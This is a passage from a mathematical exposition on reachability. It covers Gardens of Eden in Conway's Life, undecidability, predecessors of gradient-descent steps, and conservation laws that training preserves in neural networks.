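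Conway asked in 1972 whether Life has a configuration that can appear at time 1 but not at time 2, and offered $50 for the answer. In 2016 an online forum user called mtve found examples with histories of one, two and three steps. Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, proved that histories of every length n are possible. Their method starts from an infinite repeating pattern that has no predecessor except itself. Changing one cell creates a disturbance that spreads sideways by one column per step. Going back in time, the disturbance must shrink at the same speed, so after n steps there is no room left for it and the history ends.

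### A pattern that must always have been there

Salo and Törmä also found a Life pattern that can be present after any number of steps but that no run can create. It specifies the states of 584 cells, which form a 22 by 28 rectangle with eight cells missing from each corner. If the pattern is present at one step, it was present in the same place at every earlier step, although cells outside it may have been different.

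A grid without the patch therefore never gains it, much as training kept the two weights in the small network equal. A grid that starts with the patch can lose it permanently if a *glider*, a small pattern that travels across the grid, destroys it.

Salo and Törmä found it by starting from repeating patterns that Life leaves unchanged. They took a finite piece of such a pattern and used a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions, to find which of the piece's cells have the same state in every predecessor. They discarded the other cells and repeated the test on the rest until it removed no more cells. The first repeating pattern for which any cells remained was built from a 6 by 6 block.

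The patch fits inside a *still life*, a finite arrangement that never changes. Oscar Cunningham reduced this still life to 306 live cells and proved that no still life containing the patch has fewer. Because the patch must have been there from the start, no collision of gliders can build it. Goucher reports that gliders can, however, build every still life of up to 20 cells. Searches for other patches with the same property as this one have since led to a still life with 154 live cells, according to LifeWiki's *Unique father problem*.

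Conway also asked in 1972 whether a stable configuration can have only itself as a predecessor, apart from debris that fades away. The result answers one version of this question. Salo and Törmä left open a stricter version, in which the patch must include every live cell of the still life.

### Reachability in systems that can compute

For some systems, no algorithm can decide in every case whether one given state ever leads to another. Cristopher Moore, who is not the Moore of the Garden of Eden theorem, proved this for simple maps of the plane in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (1990). He showed that such a map can imitate a *Turing machine*, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of instructions. Turing machines can run any computer program.

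The translation represents the machine's whole configuration as one point in a square. It first writes the internal state onto the tape, so that everything is in a single string of 0s and 1s. It then uses the digits to the right of the machine's position as the binary digits of x, and those to the left as the binary digits of y. Moving one place along the tape doubles one coordinate and halves the other, apart from the digit that crosses over. The next instruction depends on only a few digits near the machine's position, and these determine which of finitely many blocks of the square contains the point. A map that stretches, squeezes and moves each block in its own way therefore carries out one step of the machine.

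The machine halts exactly when the point enters a certain region. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. If there were such an algorithm, a programmer could use it to write a program that halts exactly when the algorithm predicts that it won't. So no algorithm can decide for every starting point whether the point ever reaches the region.

Moore's result describes a stronger kind of unpredictability than chaos. Predictions of a chaotic system fail because small errors in measuring the starting point grow, but Moore's result holds even when the starting point is known exactly. Moore also described how a particle bouncing between finitely many parabolic mirrors could carry out the same computation, and physicists have since found undecidable questions in a growing number of physical systems, as Quanta Magazine (2025) reports.

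Individual cases of unreachability may still have proofs, but no fixed set of sound proof methods can establish every true case in such systems. If one did, a computer could alternate between running the system, which eventually reveals whether the point has entered the region if it ever does, and searching for a proof that it never will. One of the two would eventually succeed, which would solve the halting problem. Gardens of Eden are easier to prove unreachable, because each contains an orphan that proves it has no predecessor.

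Life can also imitate a computer. For configurations with finitely many live cells, it is undecidable whether one ever leads to another, since a finite pattern can keep growing, but it is decidable whether one has a predecessor. Salo and Törmä (2019), in *Gardens of Eden in the Game of Life*, proved that it is enough to put a border of dead cells, four cells wide, around a rectangle containing the live cells and check whether the result is an orphan.

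If a pattern repeats across the whole grid, its successors repeat with the same spacing. Only finitely many patterns have that spacing, so a computer can follow the successors until one recurs. The predecessors, however, need not repeat. Salo and Törmä (2023) constructed a pattern with a repeating block of 6,210 by 37,800 cells that has predecessors, none of which repeats. They also proved that no algorithm can decide for every repeating pattern whether it has a predecessor.

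### Runs of bounded length

This kind of undecidability requires runs of unlimited length. If the starting state is known, the rule is fixed and the run is limited to T steps, a computer can simulate the run and check the result. The problem becomes harder when there are many possible starting states.

*On the complexity of bounded time and precision reachability* (Bazille, Bournez and colleagues, 2016) is about whether any point in one region ever reaches another under a map made of finitely many linear pieces that join without gaps. In two dimensions, this problem is undecidable if the number of steps is unlimited. With a step limit, it is *NP-complete*. A suitable starting point is quick to check once found, but no fast general method is known for finding one.

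The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. The digits of the starting point record which numbers to include, and each step of the map reads one digit and adds the corresponding number if it is included. A point reaches the target region exactly when its chosen numbers add up to the right total. The main difficulty was that a region also contains points whose digits do not represent any choice, and the map has to keep those points from reaching the target.

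Rounding makes the problem decidable even without a step limit. If a computer stores each of d coordinates to n binary digits, there are at most about 2ⁿᵈ states, so every run eventually repeats a state. Bazille and colleagues prove that this version is PSPACE-complete, as is deciding legality on large chessboards.

Training on a real computer uses rounded numbers, and its rules can limit the number of steps. If they also allow only finitely many starting states and batches, it is decidable whether any permitted run reaches a given set of weights. But with ten choices of batch at every step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible runs of 100 steps from a single starting state, too many to replay. A proof of unreachability therefore has to rule them out together, as the parity argument does for the fifteen puzzle.

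## Whether a training step can leave some weights without a predecessor

Training can also have Gardens of Eden, which are settings of the weights that no update produces. Whether any exist depends on the loss, the step size and how the computer stores numbers.

One step of gradient descent on a fixed batch is a map from weight space to itself:

G(θ) = θ − s∇f(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, f is the loss on that batch, ∇f is its gradient and s is the step size.

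### Small steps on a smooth loss

Every setting of the weights has exactly one predecessor if the gradient changes slowly and the steps are small. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, prove this for any gradient that is *Lipschitz* with some constant L, which means that

|∇f(x) − ∇f(y)| ≤ L|x − y|

for any two points x and y. The step size must be below 1/L.

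Under these conditions, no two points share a successor. If G(x) = G(y), then x − y = s(∇f(x) − ∇f(y)), so |x − y| ≤ sL|x − y|. Because sL is less than 1, this inequality holds only if x = y.

Every point y also has a predecessor, which is the x that minimises

½|x − y|² − s f(x)

The first term curves upward at rate 1 in every direction, and the second can reduce that by at most sL. The total therefore curves upward everywhere and has a single lowest point. The gradient of the total is zero there, so x − y − s∇f(x) = 0. Rearranging gives y = x − s∇f(x), which is G(x).

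We can compute the predecessor by starting with x = y and repeatedly replacing x with y + s∇f(x). Each repetition multiplies the error by at most sL, so the guesses converge to the predecessor.

The same argument applies to each earlier step, so any weights have exactly one ancestor T steps back. If training can start from any weights, then every setting of the weights is reachable in exactly T steps, for any T, so requiring a minimum run length excludes none of them.

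Only upward curvature limits the step size, s. *Convergence guarantees for a class of non-convex and non-smooth optimization problems* (2018) proves the same result for a smooth function minus a convex one (one that never curves downward), however sharply the convex part bends. Two neighbouring points can merge only if the slope of the loss rises between them by 1/s per unit of distance, because that is the rate at which the step exactly closes the gap.

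### Two losses with one weight

Some losses have no Lipschitz constant. Take a single weight w and the loss e^(−w), which becomes steeper without limit as w decreases. One step gives

G(w) = w + s e^(−w)

The slope of G is 1 − s e^(−w), which is zero at w = ln s. The lowest value of G is therefore ln s + 1. With s = 1, no step ends below 1, so every weight below 1 is a Garden of Eden. Every weight above 1 has two predecessors. For example, w = 1 and w ≈ −0.75 both lead to about 1.37. Smaller steps lower the boundary but never remove it. For s = 0.1, it is at about −1.3.

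Some weights above 1 can also appear only early in a run. The weight w is at least 1 after one step and at least G(1) ≈ 1.37 after two. Weights between 1 and 1.37 have predecessors, but all of those predecessors are Gardens of Eden, as with the pattern 1001 in the row of cells.

Now take the loss log(1 + e^(−w)), a standard choice for sorting examples into two classes. Its gradient has the Lipschitz constant ¼, so steps below 4 give every weight exactly one predecessor. With a step size of 8,

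G(w) = w + 8/(1 + e^w)

This map rises to about 5.07 at w ≈ −1.76, falls to about 2.93 at w ≈ 1.76, then rises again. Weights between 2.93 and 5.07 have three predecessors. For instance, 0, 3.83 and −3.83 all lead to 4 or very close to it. Every weight still has at least one predecessor, because G(w) is continuous and the added term always lies between 0 and 8, so G(w) runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. Merging different weights into one therefore creates no Garden of Eden (a state without a predecessor) here, although by the Moore–Myhill theorem it would in a cellular automaton on a square grid.

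Unlike the first loss, the second has a bounded gradient. Suppose the gradient of a loss f is continuous and never longer than M. With step size s, a predecessor of y is a point x that equals y + s∇f(x). For every x, y + s∇f(x) lies in the closed ball of radius sM around y. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a closed ball to itself maps at least one point to itself, so y has a predecessor. This holds for any step size and any number of weights.

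Many training programs clip the gradient, shortening it whenever its length exceeds a set limit. Clipping makes a continuous gradient bounded and so removes all Gardens of Eden. In the first example with s = 1 and a limit of 1, every weight below 0 moves up by exactly 1, so these weights land on every value below 1.

### The gap beside a ReLU

ReLU networks can have Gardens of Eden at any step size, however small, because their gradients jump. One example is a single ReLU unit with weight w, input 1, target 1 and loss ½(ReLU(w) − 1)². If w is zero or negative, the unit is off and w stays where it is. If w is positive, a step of size 0.1 gives G(w) = 0.9w + 0.1, which is always more than 0.1. So no weight in the range 0 < w ≤ 0.1 has a predecessor. Clipping the gradient does not remove this gap, because the clipped gradient still jumps at zero.

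With a target of −1, the same unit has G(w) = 0.9w − 0.1 for positive w. The step now moves some positive weights to values between −0.1 and 0, while negative weights stay where they are. Every weight between −0.1 and 0 therefore has two predecessors, itself and a positive weight, and no weight is left without a predecessor.

### Large steps fold weight space

Without its ReLU, the small network from the first section has the loss ½(wv)² when trained on x = 1, y = 0. With a step size of 1, one training step takes five settings to w = v = 0. These are w = v = 0 itself and the four settings in which each weight is 1 or −1. A smaller step size only moves those four further out, so at 0.01 each weight is 10 or −10. The theorem for small steps does not apply because the gradient grows with the cube of the weights, so no constant L works everywhere.

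*Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (Liang and Montúfar, 2025) analyses this network for any target y, with or without *weight decay*. Weight decay adds ½λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, so a step of size s also shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − sλ. The analysis tracks only the product of the two weights and the sum of their squares. If s(|y| + λ) is below 1, every possible pair of these values has at least two predecessors, and pairs far enough from the origin have exactly three. Settings that share the same two values differ only by a swap of the weights or a change of both signs, neither of which affects the loss. Every setting of the weights therefore also has at least two predecessors, so steps merge settings throughout this weight space but leave no Garden of Eden.

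Liang and Montúfar describe the step as stretching part of weight space and folding it so that it covers itself three times. With weight decay, the repeated folding gives a fractal boundary between starting points that converge and those that diverge. In the plane of the two values, the boundary consists of three smaller copies of itself and has an estimated dimension of 1.249, compared with 1 for a smooth curve. Without weight decay, the boundary is smooth, apart from a negligible set, but the result of training is unpredictable near it because any neighbourhood of a boundary point, however small, contains starting points that converge to solutions of every possible size. Restricting the starting point to a tiny region may therefore hardly limit what training can reach.

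The pattern also appears in larger networks. Liang and Montúfar trained a three-layer ReLU network on two classes of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They coloured each starting point in a slice of weight space by the final loss that training reached from it. The picture was fractal both with and without weight decay.

For networks with polynomial activation functions, removing a negligible set provably divides weight space into pieces on which the training-step map G is a *covering map*. This means that nearby weight settings reached from the same piece have the same number of predecessors in that piece. The result holds for all but finitely many step sizes, but it does not settle whether the pieces together reach every setting.

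### Batches, momentum and weight decay

If the rules allow several batches, each batch has its own map, and weights are a Garden of Eden only if they have no predecessor under any of these maps. For the single ReLU unit, allowing a target of 0 closes the gap, because every positive weight then has a predecessor under G(w) = 0.9w. If all targets lie between 0.5 and 1, weights above 0 and up to 0.05 still have no predecessor.

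Weight decay adds λ to the upward curvature, so the step size must be below 1/(L + λ) for the small-step theorem to apply. In the exponential example with s = 1, setting λ = 0.1 moves the boundary only slightly, from 1 to about 0.995. When sλ = 1, the step erases the old weights and keeps only the gradient term. In the example with step size 8, only weights between 0 and 8 would then have predecessors. Typical values of sλ are far smaller than 1.

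Momentum changes the question more. The optimiser keeps a velocity m, an average of past gradients with the sign reversed, and moves the weights along it:

m′ = γm − (1 − γ)∇f(θ)

θ′ = θ + s m′

The number γ, often 0.9, sets how slowly old gradients fade. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, use the fact that this procedure is exactly reversible. Subtracting s m′ from the new weights gives the old ones. The gradient at the old weights then gives the old velocity:

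m = (m′ + (1 − γ)∇f(θ))/γ

Every pair of weights and velocity therefore has exactly one predecessor for a given batch. This calculation works for any step size and does not require a smooth gradient, so it also applies to ReLU networks.

Momentum can carry a run into the gap beside the ReLU. With target 1, γ = 0.9 and s = 1, the first step from zero velocity is the same as an ordinary step of size 0.1. A run that starts at w ≈ 2.57 with zero velocity overshoots the target and lands in the gap, at w = 0.05, after nine steps.

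But training normally starts with zero velocity, and a predecessor may be impossible to reach from such a start. With the exponential loss, the gradient is always negative, so the velocity never becomes negative and w only rises. For the same γ and s, weights below about −1.3 can still occur only at the start, even though every pair that includes them has a predecessor.

### Rounded weights

If two of N states share a successor, the N states have at most N − 1 successors between them, so at least one state has no predecessor. Such a state is called a Garden of Eden. Stored weights can take only finitely many values, so every real training step that sends two settings of the weights to the same result also leaves at least one setting without a predecessor.

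Rounding can merge weights that the exact step keeps distinct. Suppose a computer stores a weight as a whole number from −100 to 100. For the loss ½w² and step size 0.1, the exact step multiplies w by 0.9, so every real number has exactly one predecessor. With rounding, 4 and 5 both step to 4, because 3.6 rounds to 4 and 4.5 also rounds to 4 under the usual rule that ties go to the even number. The 201 stored values have only 181 successors, the whole numbers from −90 to 90, so the 20 stored values outside that range have no predecessor.

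Rounding can also leave some stored values without a predecessor. Where the loss curves downward, a training step pushes neighbouring weights apart. If weights are rounded to whole numbers and the step multiplies them by 1.1, then 4 becomes 4.4 and rounds to 4, but 5 becomes 5.5 and rounds to 6, so no weight leads to 5.

Rounding also makes momentum updates irreversible. Multiplying the velocity by γ discards its last digits, and running the updates backwards multiplies any error by 1/γ at each step. With γ = 0.9, an error grows about 38,000-fold over 100 steps. Maclaurin and colleagues found that naive reversal ended far from the true starting point. They restored exact reversibility by saving the discarded information, which comes to log₂(1/γ) bits per weight per step, or about 0.15 bits for γ = 0.9. This takes about 200 times less memory than saving every step in full.

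The discarded bits also give a rough count of Gardens of Eden, the states with no predecessor. With γ = 0.9 and evenly spaced stored values, multiplying the velocity by γ and rounding it leaves only about nine-tenths as many possible values. For any one batch, at least about a tenth of the pairs of weights and velocity therefore have no predecessor, though some of these may have one under a different batch.

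### What training from a random start almost surely misses

Many outcomes of random starts can be ruled out if the training step is *non-singular*, which is a weaker property than every setting of the weights having exactly one predecessor. A set of weight settings has *measure zero* if it takes up no volume, like a curve in a plane. A map is non-singular if the points it sends into any set of measure zero also form a set of measure zero, so it never squashes a region with volume into a set without any.

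*On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) proves that gradient descent is non-singular at every step size for linear networks with a squared loss. *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) gives a similar proof for approximating a matrix by a product of two others. *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) extends the result to networks with fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, including those with ReLU units. For these networks, the result holds for almost all step sizes and any batch size.

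Some step sizes are exceptions. In one example from the 2025 paper, the loss equals θ² wherever the weight θ is below −2 or above 2. A step of size 0.5 sends all of those weights to 0, because the curvature there is 2, exactly 1 divided by the step size. A step of size 0.25 only halves them.

The proof uses the factor by which G stretches or shrinks small volumes, which is the absolute value of

det(I − sH)

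where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the loss is *analytic*, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, this determinant is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. A single point where it is not zero therefore settles the matter. Elsewhere G is invertible within small patches, and countably many patches cover the space. Within each patch, only a set of measure zero can lead into a set of measure zero, and countably many such sets still have total measure zero.

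ReLU networks need an extra argument because their loss is not analytic where a unit switches on or off. Combining functions that are analytic almost everywhere can give a function that is not analytic almost everywhere. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar use the network's layered structure to prove that the loss is still analytic almost everywhere. Their proof does not cover recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly.

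*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) finds a suitable point for transformers, the networks behind most language models. When all the weights are zero, the determinant is

(1 − s²|q|²)^d

where d is the length of the model's internal vectors and q is the difference between a uniform guess about the next word and the target probabilities. The length of q is below 1, so the determinant is positive for every step size between 0 and 1. The theorem requires smooth activation functions, but each step may use a different example and step size.

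If the starting weights have a *density*, as Gaussian and uniform starts do, then they have probability zero of lying in any given set of measure zero. Tracing such a set back through T training steps, one at a time, gives a set of measure zero at each stage. The probability of starting in the earliest of these sets, and so of ending in the original one, is therefore zero. This means the final weights also have a density. In the small network, for example, a random start almost surely never leads to w = v exactly.

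This holds even if someone watches the run and picks each batch from a finite list to steer it towards the set. There are only finitely many sequences of T batches, and for each sequence, the starting weights that reach the set have measure zero. The result can fail if the data can be adjusted freely. For the loss ½(w − y)² with step size s = 0.5, setting the target to y = 2t − w takes any weight w to t in one step.

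The result also covers only finitely many steps. With the loss ½w² and s = 0.5, each step halves w. A run from a random start almost surely never reaches 0 exactly, but every run converges to 0.

Non-singularity can still rule out some points as limits of training. Lee and colleagues prove that gradient descent with small steps from a random start almost surely does not converge to a *strict saddle*, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss curves downward in some direction. For example, the loss ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y² has a strict saddle at the origin. Only starts on the line y = 0 converge to it, and that line has measure zero. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar show that large steps can rule out even the best solutions. For the loss ½(1 − wv)² and step size s, almost no start converges to a solution where w² + v² exceeds 2/s. Every solution has w² + v² ≥ 2, so with a step size above 1 almost no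 start converges to any solution.

The density result needs a separate argument when training uses momentum. If runs start with zero velocity, their starting pairs of weights and velocity lie in a set of measure zero in the space of all such pairs, so the distribution of starting pairs has no density.

These results assume exact real numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that a language model's weights are not exact real numbers. Two independent Gaussian real numbers are almost surely different, but in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, they are equal about once in 1,100 pairs, because the format has only 128 values between one power of two and the next.

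### Why a Gaussian start excludes no region

An *open* region contains a small ball around each of its points, and a Gaussian distribution gives every such ball positive probability, unlike a set of measure zero. Since the starting weights count as reached, every open region is reachable from a Gaussian start, whatever the loss and the optimiser.

Requiring at least one step matters only if G leaves open regions without predecessors. If G is continuous and every setting of the weights has a predecessor, the points that G maps into an open region also form an open region, so the original region keeps a positive probability after any number of steps. For the exponential loss with s = 1, the weights below 1 have positive probability at the start but zero probability after one step.

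The positive probabilities can be extremely small. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, a particular weight starts above 1 with probability about 10⁻⁵⁴⁵. Real programs cannot draw such a value at all. The Box–Muller method, a common way to generate Gaussian numbers, never gives a result more than about 8.6 standard deviations from zero if its input is a random number with 53 binary digits.

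Initial weights are bounded in practice, and this can make whole regions of weight space unreachable. For example, with the exponential loss and an initial weight w between 0 and 1, every training step raises w, so no run reaches a weight below 0.

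## Quantities that training preserves

A set of weights can have a predecessor and still be unreachable from a particular start, because training may preserve a quantity that differs between the two sets of weights. Parity rules out some chess positions in the same way. In the small network of the first section, weights that started equal stayed equal. This is a special case of a rule that also covers unequal weights and is exact when the training steps are infinitely small.

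### A law for two weights

Take the network f(x) = uvx, where v is the weight of the single hidden unit, u is the output weight and there is no ReLU. The hidden activation is vx. The loss depends on the weights only through the product uv, so let g be its derivative with respect to that product. The slope of the loss is then gv for u and gu for v, and gradient flow moves the weights at the rates

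du/dt = −gv

dv/dt = −gu

The rate of change of u² − v² is therefore

2u(−gv) − 2v(−gu) = 0

The terms cancel for any value of g, so u² − v² stays constant for any loss and any data, even if the data change during training.

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, call a function of the weights a *conservation law* if gradient flow keeps it constant from every starting point and on every dataset. A smooth function is a conservation law exactly when its gradient is at right angles to every loss gradient that data can produce. Here every loss gradient is a multiple of (v, u), which is at right angles to (2u, −2v), the gradient of u² − v², so u² − v² is a conservation law.

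### An activation that training cannot reach

Suppose training starts at u = √3, v = 0 and uses the single example x = 1, y = 2 with the loss ½(uv − 2)². The product uv is too small at first, so v rises, and then u rises too. The quantity u² − v² stays at 3 throughout.

Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, solve for the end point. If c is the starting value of u² − v² and α is the product that fits the data, a run with positive weights that converges ends at

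u = √((c + √(c² + 4α²))/2), v = α/u

With c = 3 and α = 2, this gives u = 2 and v = 1. The run approaches (2, 1) but doesn't reach it in finite time, so the hidden activation at x = 1, which starts at 0, always stays below 1.

The weights (u, v) = (1, 2) compute the same function, 2x, and fit the example equally well. Training cannot reach them because it preserves the starting value of u² − v², which differs from their value of −3. A hidden activation of 2 at x = 1 is also unreachable, since it would need v = 2.

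Whether training can produce a hidden activation of 2 at x = 1 depends on the target. This activation requires v = 2, and the law u² − v² = 3 then gives u = √7. If the rules allow the target 2√7 ≈ 5.29, the run converges to that point and the activation approaches 2. With any larger target, v passes through 2 during training. If the rules allow every target, v can take any value, so the law restricts the weights to a curve but excludes no hidden activation at x = 1.

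Weights can also have the right value of u² − v² and still be unreachable. At (−2, −1), for example, the network computes 2x and u² − v² = 3. But u² − v² = 3 is a hyperbola with two separate branches, and gradient flow cannot jump from the branch with positive u to the one with negative u. So a test based only on u² − v² never rules out reachable weights, but it misses some unreachable ones. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two-weight network to illustrate such disconnected sets.

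### Laws for whole layers

For a larger network, let v_i be the list of weights entering hidden unit i and u_i the list of weights leaving it. A dot between two lists means the sum of the products of their entries. In a network of two linear layers, gradient flow keeps

u_i·u_j − v_i·v_j

constant for every pair of hidden units, including i = j.

To see why, take one example with input x, and let δ be the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the outputs. Then u_i changes at the rate −(v_i·x)δ, and v_i at the rate −(u_i·δ)x. Both u_i·u_j and v_i·v_j therefore change at the same rate,

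−(v_i·x)(u_j·δ) − (v_j·x)(u_i·δ)

and their difference stays constant. Averaging over many examples does not affect this.

With ReLU units, the cancellation fails when one unit of a pair is on and the other is off. Only the laws with i = j still hold, so training preserves the squared length of u_i minus the squared length of v_i for each hidden unit i. The unit's bias counts as one of its incoming weights.

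Attention layers, which let a language model combine information from different parts of a text, have conservation laws of the linear kind. Each attention head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices, Q and K, determine how much one position in the text draws on another, and the value and output matrices, V and O, determine what information passes between them. Q and K affect the result only through their product, as do V and O. If q_i and k_i are matching columns of Q and K, then q_i·q_j − k_i·k_j stays constant during training, and the same holds for V and O.

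Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, proved that these are all the laws of a single attention head. They also showed that a skip connection, which adds a block's input to its output, leaves the block's laws unchanged, because the added input does not depend on the block's weights. In the convolutional networks they examined, however, no law involves only the last layer of one block and the first layer of the next.

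### Counting the laws

If training keeps u² − v² constant, it also keeps (u² − v²)³ constant, but this second law doesn't rule out any more weights. Marcotte and colleagues therefore count laws as independent only if their gradients are linearly independent at every point.

At any setting of the weights, a conserved quantity cannot change along the loss gradient of any possible example, or along any combination of these gradients. It also cannot change along directions that appear only when training alternates between examples. Suppose training moves the weights slightly along one gradient, then along another, then back along the first and back along the second. The weights may end up slightly away from where they started, and the direction of this displacement is the *Lie bracket* of the two gradients. Similarly, a car cannot move directly sideways, but a driver can shift it sideways by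 steering while moving forwards and backwards.

The gradients, their brackets, the brackets of those and so on form a *Lie algebra*. Marcotte and colleagues prove that a network with D weights has exactly D − k independent conservation laws near the given weight setting if the algebra spans k dimensions throughout that neighborhood. Their program adds brackets until the number of dimensions stops growing.

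The model f(x) = uvx has two weights, and its gradients at any point lie along one direction, so training has one conservation law. A ReLU network with three inputs, four hidden units, two outputs and no biases has 20 weights. Its gradients typically span 16 dimensions and their Lie brackets add none, which leaves four conservation laws, one per hidden unit.

In linear networks, brackets can reduce the number of conservation laws. A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs has eight weights, but its output depends on them only through the four entries of the product matrix. The gradients span four dimensions and the brackets add a fifth, which leaves three conservation laws (eight minus five). Nguyen and Montúfar compare these laws with the network's symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave its output the same. There are four independent symmetries, so not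 every symmetry gives a conserved quantity, contrary to what a loose analogy with Noether's theorem in physics might suggest.

The missing law affects what can be proved unreachable. If this network learns to multiply both inputs by the same nonzero number, the laws and the requirement to fit the data leave a one-parameter family of possible end points. The laws determine how strongly each layer stretches its inputs, but not which member of the family a run reaches.

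### Which modern networks have laws

The known laws depend heavily on the type of layer:

| Part of the network | What gradient flow keeps constant |
|---|---|
| two linear layers | u_i·u_j − v_i·v_j for each pair of hidden units |
| ReLU layer | squared length of u_i minus squared length of v_i for each hidden unit |
| GELU or SiLU layer | nothing |
| SwiGLU layer | squared length of the output weights minus that of the ungated input weights, for each hidden unit |
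| attention | q_i·q_j − k_i·k_j within each head, and the same for V and O |
| attention with rotary positions | squared length of each pair of columns of Q minus that of the matching pair in K; V and O as above |
| mixture-of-experts router | sum of the experts' routing weights |
| softmax classifier | for each input feature, the sum of its weights over all classes |

*Intrinsic Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval, August 2025) extended the ReLU result to networks of any depth. It proved that a fully connected network with at least two units in every layer has one law per hidden unit and no others, as long as at most one weight is zero. The proof concerns quantities that stay constant for every loss that depends on the weights through products along paths from input to output. The 2023 paper had left open whether training data can generate all the gradient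 directions of such losses in a deep ReLU network. If the data cannot, there could be more laws.

Extra conservation laws exist in special cases. *Transformative or Conservative?* gives the example of a network with two residual blocks and four weights. It normally has two known laws, but gains a third wherever three particular weights have the same sign.

The August 2025 paper also proves that, near almost any setting of a ReLU network's weights, the path products and the conserved quantities together determine the weights. In the two-weight network, for example, the product uv and the starting value of u² − v² determine u and v up to flipping both signs. So if a network's starting weights are known, the function it has learned may largely determine its hidden activations.

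In June 2026, Tran and colleagues proved that layers with GELU or SiLU activation functions, which are smooth alternatives to ReLU, have no conservation laws. Doubling the input of a ReLU unit doubles its output, so halving the unit's outgoing weights then leaves the network's function unchanged. This does not work for GELU or SiLU. SwiGLU layers, which many recent language models use, multiply a SiLU unit by a linear one. The linear part can still be rescaled, so these layers have one law per hidden unit, but that law does not restrict the weights of the SiLU part.

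The same paper covers attention with several heads and with rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their positions in the text. It also covers mixture-of-experts layers, where a router decides how much each of several sub-networks contributes. The method does not extend directly to layer normalisation, which rescales activations between layers, or to stacks of several attention layers. A transformer contains both, so there is no proof that the list of preserved quantities is complete for a whole transformer.

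In September 2026, Nguyen and Montúfar reported a missing step in the June proof for attention with several heads. The proof derives equations that every law must satisfy, but does not show that each solution is locally a function of the known laws. They gave a complete proof for this kind of attention and for grouped-query attention, in which several queries share one key, but not for rotary encoding. They also found the complete list of laws for a broad class of deep networks whose activation functions are powers, such as z². For deep linear networks with square matrices, they proved only an upper limit on the number of laws.

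### What is left after finite steps

Real training takes finite steps, and most conservation laws then hold only approximately. One step of size s on the two-weight network gives

u′ = u − sgv

v′ = v − sgu

Squaring and subtracting gives

u′² − v′² = (1 − s²g²)(u² − v²)

In the example that starts at (√3, 0), g starts at −2, so a step of size 0.1 reduces u² − v² from 3 to 2.88. Later steps reduce it less, because g shrinks as the fit improves. The run converges to about (1.956, 1.022), where u² − v² is about 2.78. The hidden activation at x = 1 therefore goes slightly above 1, which is impossible under gradient flow. With a step size of 0.01, the activation ends at about 1.002.

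A weaker test still works if s|g| is below 1 at every step, because u² − v² then stays positive and never increases. The weights (1, 2) therefore remain unreachable. A run that converges to uv = 2 must end with v between 1 and √2 ≈ 1.41, so the final activation still cannot be 2. If s|g| exceeds 1, u² − v² changes sign. For example, one step of size 1 from (√3, 0) takes it from 3 to −9. If u² − v² starts at zero, it stays at zero for every step size, which is why the weights stayed equal in the first section.

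For a general law h, Marcotte and colleagues prove in their 2025 paper on transformers that after k steps of stochastic gradient descent

average of |h(θ_k) − h(θ_0)| ≤ ½ C_h C_L (s_1² + … + s_k²)

Here C_h limits the curvature of h, and C_L limits the average squared length of the gradient. With a constant step size s, the limit on the total drift after k steps grows in proportion to s²k. Covering the same distance with steps half as large takes about twice as many steps, so this limit roughly halves.

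The limit applies to an average over random batches, so an individual run can drift further. Proving that no run reaches a state requires bounds on all reachable weights. C_L is also often unknown for deep networks.

Over short runs, the measured drift matches the predicted scaling. Marcotte and colleagues trained an 18-layer image classifier for 50 steps at several step sizes, and the drift grew with the square of the step size. Tran and colleagues found the same pattern in image and language models, where the drift also grew in proportion to the number of steps.

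The evidence for conservation is weaker in longer runs. Nguyen and Montúfar trained a six-layer language model on Shakespeare for 20,000 steps without weight decay. They compared the drift in each conserved difference with the drift in the corresponding sum, which no conservation law covers. Many of the differences drifted less than the sums, especially for queries and keys. For the values and outputs in two of the layers, the differences drifted less only for about the first 5,000 steps.

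### Weight decay and other optimisers

Weight decay shrinks conserved quantities even when the steps are infinitely small. With decay strength λ, gradient flow gives

u² − v² = (its starting value) × e^(−2λt)

after time t. A single finite step multiplies u² − v² by (1 − sλ)² − s²g². For example, with s = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, decay alone reduces it to about 14 per cent of its starting value over 10,000 steps.

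The law remains useful despite the shrinkage if the decay schedule and the training time are known. Multiplying the weights by the factor that undoes the decay restores the conserved value, and *Transformative or Conservative?* proves that every law with weight decay comes from an ordinary one in this way. If the training time is unlimited, though, starting with u² − v² = 3 rules out only values above 3 and values of zero or less.

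With momentum, the conservation laws involve the velocity and the time as well as the weights, and there are generally fewer of them. Adam, a popular optimiser for language models, divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. In a simplified version with infinitely small steps, every weight moves at the same speed, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. Marcotte and colleagues found no conservation laws for this version in numerical tests on linear and attention layers, except in the two-weight case, where |u| − |v| stays constant.

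Under that law, the earlier example has a different end point. Starting from (√3, 0), the end point must satisfy u − v = √3 and uv = 2, so the run approaches about (2.52, 0.79). It can no longer reach the weights (2, 1), where gradient flow ended.

### Constraints that hold at any step size

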